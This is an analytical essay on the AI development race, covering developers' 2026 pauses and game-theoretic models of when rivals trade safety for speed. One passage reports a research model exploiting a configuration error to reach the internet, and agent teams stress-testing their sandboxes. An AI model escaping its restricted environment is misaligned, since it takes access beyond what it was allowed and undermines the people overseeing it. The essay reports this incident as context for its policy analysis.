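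Competition is only part of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic (2026) also reports that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that government action on safety had been slow. It adds that some of the stricter safeguards may be impossible without collective action, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. RAND researchers consider that protection impossible at present and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company would need that help even if it had no competitors. Anthropic's explanation also isn't strong evidence on its own, because a company that simply found its pledge inconvenient could blame its rivals too.

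Many of the people who build the models agree with this argument, though. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

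The signatories' personal comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and wanted a coordinated slowdown, because nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that the laboratories would voluntarily start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic considered American support existential for "the liberties of the free world". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that international competition would keep shrinking the margin for error. They all signed the same request, but people with these views could easily disagree about when to slow down and whether to do so without China.

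Within months, two of the signatories' employers had each slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models attempt tasks and receive scores, and stopped running its frontier models internally. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

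OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems and found several other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported in October.

Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he expects them to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

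Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, although a broker also recommended them that day and the company joined a major stock index. The commercial cost may come later, because customers won't notice the delay until they would have been using the postponed model. If the pause continues past January, the effects could appear in the second half of 2027.

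These pauses show that a developer can slow down alone despite competition. But they were brief, and six weeks is far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks it would take to reduce the risk greatly. OpenAI also had a private reason to stop, since it needed to contain its own models whatever its rivals did. It remains plausible that a developer can pause alone for weeks, but not for long enough to solve the problem that all developers face.

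One developer's restraint may also lower the risk by more than a little, because others may imitate it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, according to Anthropic, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that followed. They think a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action. But publishing a safety policy is much easier than halting a training run, so we can't infer from the number of companies that copied the policy how many would copy a pause. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

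### Would developers prefer joint restraint?

The best evidence that they would comes from 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his proposal to pace the frontier. He wanted developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting technical progress. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to slow down, and Elon Musk also expressed support. By Berkowitz's count, the four biggest laboratories, including Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind, had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

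Endorsing a slower pace is easy, and the leaders who do so also want to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that both Altman and Amodei have said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In September, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. A developer in the lead can easily support restraint that preserves everyone's position, while one that is behind might want to catch up first. Still, the lead has changed so often that few of the top companies can be sure a slowdown would leave them in the position they want.

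Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down, UA.News reports. President Trump was also sceptical. Neither runs a frontier developer, but Huang would lose orders if developers built fewer models, and Trump's government would have to pass and enforce any American limits.

Developers may also favour restraint for reasons that have little to do with safety. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower race would suit them financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, developers are more likely to prefer joint restraint, but there is less reason to assume that it would benefit the public. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about price wars, which are a collective action problem for companies but save their customers money.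 The law forbids many agreements between competitors for this reason, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. The people supposedly trapped in the race include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four met and decided they wanted one, and whether they couldn't work out how to verify and police it. An agreement would also need China's leader, but Grace asks what the obstacle would be, and whether the four really couldn't contact him or offer him something he wants.

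She published this in April. In September the four laboratories needed only hours to agree in public, which supports part of her case. But on 30 November Amodei and Altman were still publishing separate proposals. Amodei wanted Congress to empower a regulator that could block dangerous models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, but didn't specify the government's role or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate its proposed measure of intelligence differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

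So part of the answer to Grace's question is that the leaders haven't settled what they would agree to, who would check compliance or whether it would be legal. People have overcome ordinary difficulties like these before. Her post is most useful as a warning that the lack of an agreement doesn't show that one is hard to reach. The leaders might not have tried very hard, or they might want to win more than they want to slow down.

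### When the rivals are states

A narrower version of the argument still holds among companies. There is good evidence that safety work slows developers down, and that a developer loses a great deal if it falls far behind. The worst disasters would probably harm every developer. The claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong, though none has yet shown that it can do so for long. The least certain premise is that all of them would prefer joint restraint. Their leaders have endorsed it only in general terms, and each may have in mind a version that suits their own company.

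The argument changes when the rivals are the United States and China, partly because the American lead is larger than any single company's. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. If all the American developers paused for six weeks while the Chinese ones kept going at full speed, the pause would use up about a fifth of the average gap.

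If American developers slowed down, however, Chinese ones might not keep going at full speed, because they learn from American models' outputs and from methods that American developers have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven. If American developers held back releases for six months, Chinese ones would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Restricting American developers' computing power would shrink their lead more, but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, but they suggest that a leading country that slowed down alone would lose less of its lead than the argument assumes. It could also reduce the risk by more, since its followers would partly slow down too.

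But states also have more to fear from losing. A company that loses the race may go bankrupt, while a government may expect its rival to use AI for military domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still argue that racing is against a state's own interest. They start with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assume: 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both do, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. They then reduce the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

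Even on the revised payoffs, racing is the better choice for a state that has any doubt that its rival will hold back. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are equally good, but if the rival races, racing is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but this result depends only on the order.

Their case also depends on the claim that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. If racing makes the rival certain to race, then racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival reciprocates and 0 if it doesn't, so holding back is better whenever the chance of reciprocation is above one in three. If the rival would do the same thing either way, racing remains the safer choice. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether China would respond to American restraint, and the United States to Chinese restraint. In 2025,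 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that governments weren't yet in a race, because they were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. They cited a review that had found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. This evidence predates the acceleration that Amodei describes, so it needs updating.

Dasdan is more pessimistic about states, citing the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on limiting such weapons. But countries already at war have little common interest in restraint, so this is weak evidence about countries at peace.

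States also have no government above them to enforce an agreement. Unlike two companies, the United States and China could agree to slow down without risk of violating competition law, but no court could fine either of them for breaking the agreement. Some strategists suggest that the two countries could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work for a while but doubt it would last, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers make progress without large data centres that a rival can find and attack. Deterrence could also lead one government to fire missiles at a building where it mistakenly believed the other was secretly training a dangerous model.

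## Models of how rivalry lowers safety, and a test with human players

In the games so far, each party has mostly chosen between racing and holding back. But a developer that races must also decide how careful to be. It can test a model for another month or release it now, and waiting is more likely to lose it the lead when a rival is close behind. Researchers who model this choice mostly find that rivalry lowers safety. They disagree about whether extra rivals lower safety further, and about whether developers are safer when they know how well their rivals are doing.

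### How much safety a lead can buy

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

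Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place. If it wins with safety s, the follower gets (1 − e)s on average. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s minus the lead. Its AI then works with about that probability, and since its own success is worth 1, that is also its payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if

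s − lead > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of lead/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, min(1, lead/e), for a race in which everyone's capabilities are public.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. To be completely safe, the leader would need a lead of 1 when enmity is 1, or 0.5 when enmity is 0.5.

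At e = 0.5 this is a coordination failure, because both developers would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8, so an agreement to take full precautions would need an enforcer. At e = 1 the follower gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so it has no reason to sign an agreement unless someone compensates it.

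Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds another proposal to a race model, under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. A follower that edges ahead by any margin takes the whole prize, so it has a strong reason to cut a little more safety than the leader. The formula also depends on how much precautions slow a developer down. If they reduced speed by half as much, the leader would choose twice the safety for the same lead, up to the maximum of 1. The follower would still have an incentive to undercut the leader, but at a higher level of safety.

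### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They assign each team a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to be large compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. A team may know nobody's capability (not even its own), only its own, or everyone's.

If nobody knows anything, all n teams choose the same level of safety. A small cut, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1. Putting numbers into this formula and the corresponding ones for the other two cases gives these chances of disaster when e = 1:

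| μ | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, because they can't tell when cutting a corner would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts its safety when the second team is close behind. As μ grows, it remains much more likely that the top two teams are close than that every team is weak.

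The exception is when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and e = μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. A small lead lets a team take more precautions when its rival doesn't much mind losing, but only if the team knows it is ahead.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 can compare their released models on public tests, and the lead on one index has typically lasted about seven weeks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when capabilities are known and the lead is small. But developers know less about each other's unreleased models, so public rankings may make their positions look clearer than they are.

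This could be a problem for verification. An inspector who confirms that a rival is taking its promised precautions makes an agreement easier to keep. But if the inspector also reveals that the rival is only a few weeks behind, the leader may cut its own precautions. Embedded evaluators would learn both things, so it matters what they are allowed to pass on. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

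### When luck also decides the race

The danger of public information depends partly on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a measure of how much small leads matter, called decisiveness, or m. Two states again trade safety against performance. The state with the better score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. At m = 0 each state has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.1 gives the state with the better score a 65% chance at m = 6 and a 99% chance at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, lead/e), as in the earlier model.

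More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. When states can see each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are close and cut their safety drastically. If luck plays a large part, the first effect is stronger and public information is safer than private information, but public information is more dangerous if small leads are decisive. In an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, it becomes more dangerous at about m = 6, where a gap of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. A state that doesn't know even its own capability is always at least as safe as one that does.

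Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers can then better predict what their effort will achieve. Frontier AI currently seems to fit this description, since each model builds on methods that worked for the last. If so, the original warning about public capabilities still applies. If a developer needed an entirely new idea to reach the next stage, luck would matter more and the developer would have less reason to skimp on safety.

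Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they aren't a test of it. The missile case is also mainly evidence that fear made a state build faster, and gives little evidence of how carefully the state built.

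In one extension, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, for example because both states test dangerous systems before either wins. This makes both states less careful, because neither takes into account that its precautions also protect the other. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both contribute equally to overall safety, each state takes half the precautions it would if only the winner's mattered, unless it had safety to spare.

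In Papenhausen's model, a dangerous loser had the opposite effect, because a party could avoid adding a second danger by staying out of the race. In the present model, both states are always in the race and overall safety is an average of their efforts, so each has less influence over it. So whether a shared danger makes rivals more careful depends on whether a developer can remove part of the danger by acting alone.

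### Does every extra rival add danger?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take large risks, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two.

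In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more rivals mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Papenhausen's parties joined a rival's race for the same reason. This could explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely warn about AI and still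 spend billions on building it, though one who was exaggerating the danger would behave the same way.

Extra resources always speed up development, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk, because firms spend part of the increase on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race but increase it in one with few competitors. These results depend on firms having to trade speed against safety within a limited budget. If developers could easily raise more money for safety without slowing down, there would be less reason to expect extra rivals to reduce safety spending.

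One of the same economists found nearly the opposite in an earlier paper on dangerous technologies. According to Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. All the players end up equally reckless, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If this is right, merging five developers into two would not help, but persuading the most reckless one to change could help a great deal.

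*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a third model, in which laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The effect of adding a laboratory depends on how the industry's total hazard changes. If the total hazard at a given share is the same however many laboratories there are, each laboratory counts a smaller part of it as its own and races harder. If each new laboratory brings its own hazard, the others may slow down when it joins. The overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more laboratories could cause a disaster.

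Gan also estimates how much rivalry matters compared with the sharing of harm. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all chose the research share that was jointly best for them, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

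The laboratories race because each wants the prize for arriving before its rivals and because each bears only a third of the hazard it creates. Removing either cause reduces the risk, by an amount that depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%. Making each laboratory answer for all the harm it causes would therefore leave a substantial part of the problem.

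These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that laboratories in the model choose to race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong real laboratories' motives would have to be for them to race that fast, but not whether they do.

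In Gan's model, most of the risk of catastrophe remains if laboratories do more safety research but keep racing. Requiring every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. This result depends on an assumption that five times as much computing power makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. A breakthrough that made safety research much more productive would change the result.

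### When taking risks is better for every racer

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when more safety is not an improvement, whereas all the models above treat it as one. Their developers race through W rounds of work for a final prize B, and share a smaller benefit b from sales in every round. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at speed s (here s means speed, not safety). With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Inspectors may also catch it in any round, and it then earns nothing from that round's sales.

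The developers in this model belong to a large population and meet in pairs. They tend to imitate whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium, so successful strategies spread. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

The first case is a short race, in which the final prize B is worth far more than the sales along the way. Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds, so each earns an average of B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast and earn s times as much per round, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. Both developers therefore do better on average if both are safe when p > 1 − 1/s.

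Whether safety spreads is a separate question. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, unless it suffers a setback, while the safe one gets almost nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, safety earns more on average only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). Developers that start safely and then copy their opponent don't change this, because they never catch up after falling behind in the first round.

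If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where mutual safety is better for both but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above 78% is the compliance zone, where safety spreads without any regulation. Below 33% is the innovation zone, where both developers do better if both take risks. The payoffs at four levels of risk show how these zones relate to the games described earlier. They are in units of B/W, and a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets roughly 0:

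| Risk of a setback | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Stag hunt | Safe |

The dilemma zone thus contains two problems. Up to a risk of about 67%, safety needs enforcement, while between 67% and 78% credible assurance could be enough. Even in the compliance zone, two unsafe developers are in equilibrium because neither gains by switching to safety alone. Safety takes over there because developers occasionally try something new and others copy what works.

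In the innovation zone, a rule that forces both developers to be safe makes them worse off. At a 20% risk, it cuts their payoff from 0.60 to 0.50, about a sixth. This is why Han and colleagues warn against blanket regulation. But the loss from not regulating can be larger. At a 60% risk, developers without the rule get 0.30 instead of 0.50, a loss of two fifths. A regulator that didn't know the risk would have to weigh these two possible losses against each other, and nobody has measured the risk for frontier AI.

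Two assumptions create the innovation zone. One is that developers judge their success by earnings per round, so the same prize is worth 50% more if they reach it in two thirds of the time. The other is that only outcomes for the racers count. A setback harms the developer that took the risk and, in an extended version, its competitors, but nobody outside the race. If outsiders were harmed too, a 20% chance of disaster could easily outweigh an earlier prize. The case against blanket regulation therefore applies much better to business failures than to a loss of control over AI.

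In a long race, sales along the way matter more than the distant final prize, and inspection can instead make developers more careful than is good for them. Take Han and colleagues' usual values, with sales worth 4 per round and a safety cost of 1, and suppose that inspectors catch an unsafe developer half the time and the risk of a setback is 20%. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. A developer that cut corners alone would earn 0.96, so neither does, even though each would earn 1.2 if both did. The calculation again leaves out outsiders, who might welcome the extra care.

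Adding competitors enlarges the dilemma zone in both kinds of race. In a short race, it also eliminates the compliance zone, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

### People racing for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a version of this game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of strangers played online as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose to develop their technology safely, which moved them one step forward, or unsafely, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

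Players who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of loss was the share of rounds the player had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who played unsafely in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

The experimenters recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction, and participants chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both groups.

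The higher maximum risk may have made so little difference partly because players didn't need to play unsafely throughout. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always played safely, a single unsafe move was enough to win, and it carried a risk of about 7% when the maximum was 60% and 10% when it was 90%. The maximum mattered much more if both players were always unsafe. They could then expect 27 points each at 60% and only 7 at 90%, compared with 59 each if both always played safely.

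The experimenters added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Its members played unsafely 64% of the time according to the summary statistics, although one caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference. The difference is hard to interpret because the group played after the other two, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference also isn't statistically significant in the main analysis, which adjusts for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

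Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to play unsafely after their opponent had done so. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. In an analysis that allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the effect is smaller and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation could therefore come from reckless people being paired with each other. Still, players copy their opponents in many other repeated games, so there is likely some real effect.

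The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often if both players had been safe in the previous round, but the effect was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In a simpler version, being *ahead* was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The experimenters hadn't predicted either pattern in advance, and they say the results don't establish cause and effect. Until someone repeats the experiment with the title's finding preregistered as a prediction, it is safer to conclude that people respond to what a rival does than that they panic when they fall behind.

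The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Showing this would require a comparison group that played alone. From their results, Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure. This may be good advice, but they didn't test it, because they varied only the risk.

Drawing conclusions about companies is harder still, because participants had only about 20 minutes and could win at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. They couldn't talk to each other, make an agreement or ask for a referee, and their accidents harmed nobody else. A company has lawyers, regulators, a reputation and months to decide, and its managers may lose their jobs or endanger strangers. Some of these differences would make a company more careful than a participant, but others, such as investors who can replace a slow chief executive, could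 make it less so.

A small experiment is better suited to testing the models' assumptions. Many of the models assume that racers take more care when their private risk is greater, but this experiment found no sign of that between risks of 60% and 90%. If the same were true of developers, making them lose more from accidents would improve safety less than the models predict, and assurance about rivals would improve it more. Anthropic's decision in February to tie some of its safeguards to its competitors' conduct suggests that companies do respond to what their rivals do. But Anthropic gave several reasons, and it is only one company.

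## Models of when rivals hold back without an enforcer

In most of the models so far, each party chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers choose repeatedly, and they can watch their rivals, speed up when a rival does, and resume work after a pause. A developer tempted to stop holding back therefore has to consider how its rival will respond, and that may be enough to deter it.

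In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the conditions under which two profit-maximising firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. The paper is dated 24 September, twelve days after Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

In one model, each firm chooses how fast its AI capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). It can change speed at any moment, and development costs nothing. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that is safe given the current state of alignment research and institutions. This threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing.

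The risk of disaster depends only on the more capable firm's position and is zero unless that firm is above the threshold. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, meaning they develop at speed g along the threshold, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) and there is no risk.

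One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. Fudenberg and Koh don't specify the unit of time. If we take it to be ten years, racing adds 20% a year to a firm's own profit and takes 10% a year from its rival's. Safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

### Three ranges of danger

Suppose first that two firms start level at the threshold and each has to choose between racing and pacing once and for all. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. A firm's payoff is then 1 divided by the discount rate plus the hazard minus the growth rate of its profit. If both pace, that is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, equivalent to four years of profit at the starting rate. The other payoffs depend on the hazard:

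| | Hazard of 4% a year | Hazard of 9% a year | Hazard of 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace (R) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Race while the rival paces (T) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Both race (P) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Pace while the rival races (S) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The game changes at hazards of 5% and 10% a year (0.5 and 1 in the paper's units). A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, it loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival takes less from it.

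Fudenberg and Koh find the same two cutoffs when firms can change speed at every moment and base their choices on the current positions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), always racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. A firm that broke away would gain even if its rival raced from then on.
- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never did.

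If the hazard grows with distance, the cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

The ability to respond matters most in the middle range. There, firms that choose only once face a prisoner's dilemma and both race, while firms that can watch each other may pace instead, even with no one to fine them.

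In the lowest range, both firms prefer the race, even though a hazard of 4% a year means about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years.

### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9, or 9% a year. When neither of two firms is ahead, each gets a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

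Suppose that one firm has reached the threshold and its rival is a year of racing behind. If the leader paces, the rival catches up in two years. If the rival then keeps racing, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader gains two safe years but loses its lead, which leaves it worse off by about 19 days' profit. If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formulas, which leaves the leader better off by about three months' profit.

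The leader therefore can't bring about the better equilibrium just by setting an example. As in a stag hunt, it has to expect its rival to respond. The follower has no reason to slow down first, because its speed doesn't affect the danger while it is behind. If it did slow down, the leader would have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to do so.

Because both outcomes are equilibria, the model can't predict which will occur. But it suggests public statements like those made in September could be useful. If firms can see each other's speed and the hazard is in the middle range, a firm that expects its rival to pace wants to pace too, so a promise to pace can be believable.

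Such a promise can come too late. If both firms are already above the threshold, they remain exposed to the hazard while safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 9% a year, two tied firms prefer pausing to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. If the wait is longer, racing is more profitable, even though it eventually ends in disaster.

### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by staying at the threshold. With a constant hazard of 3% a year, permanent joint pacing is impossible if safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. At 80% of the maximum speed, joint pacing is possible when the hazard is above 2%, and always racing stops being an equilibrium above 4%, so both equilibria exist at 3%. At 90%, these cutoffs fall to 1% and 2%, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium at 3%.

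A higher hazard also favours pacing, so reducing the danger can lead rivals to stop holding back, as in Papenhausen's model. With g at 0.5, cutting the hazard from 9% to 4% a year would eliminate the pacing equilibrium. Safety research helps rivals hold back if it raises the threshold faster, but it can discourage restraint if it only makes AI less dangerous above the threshold.

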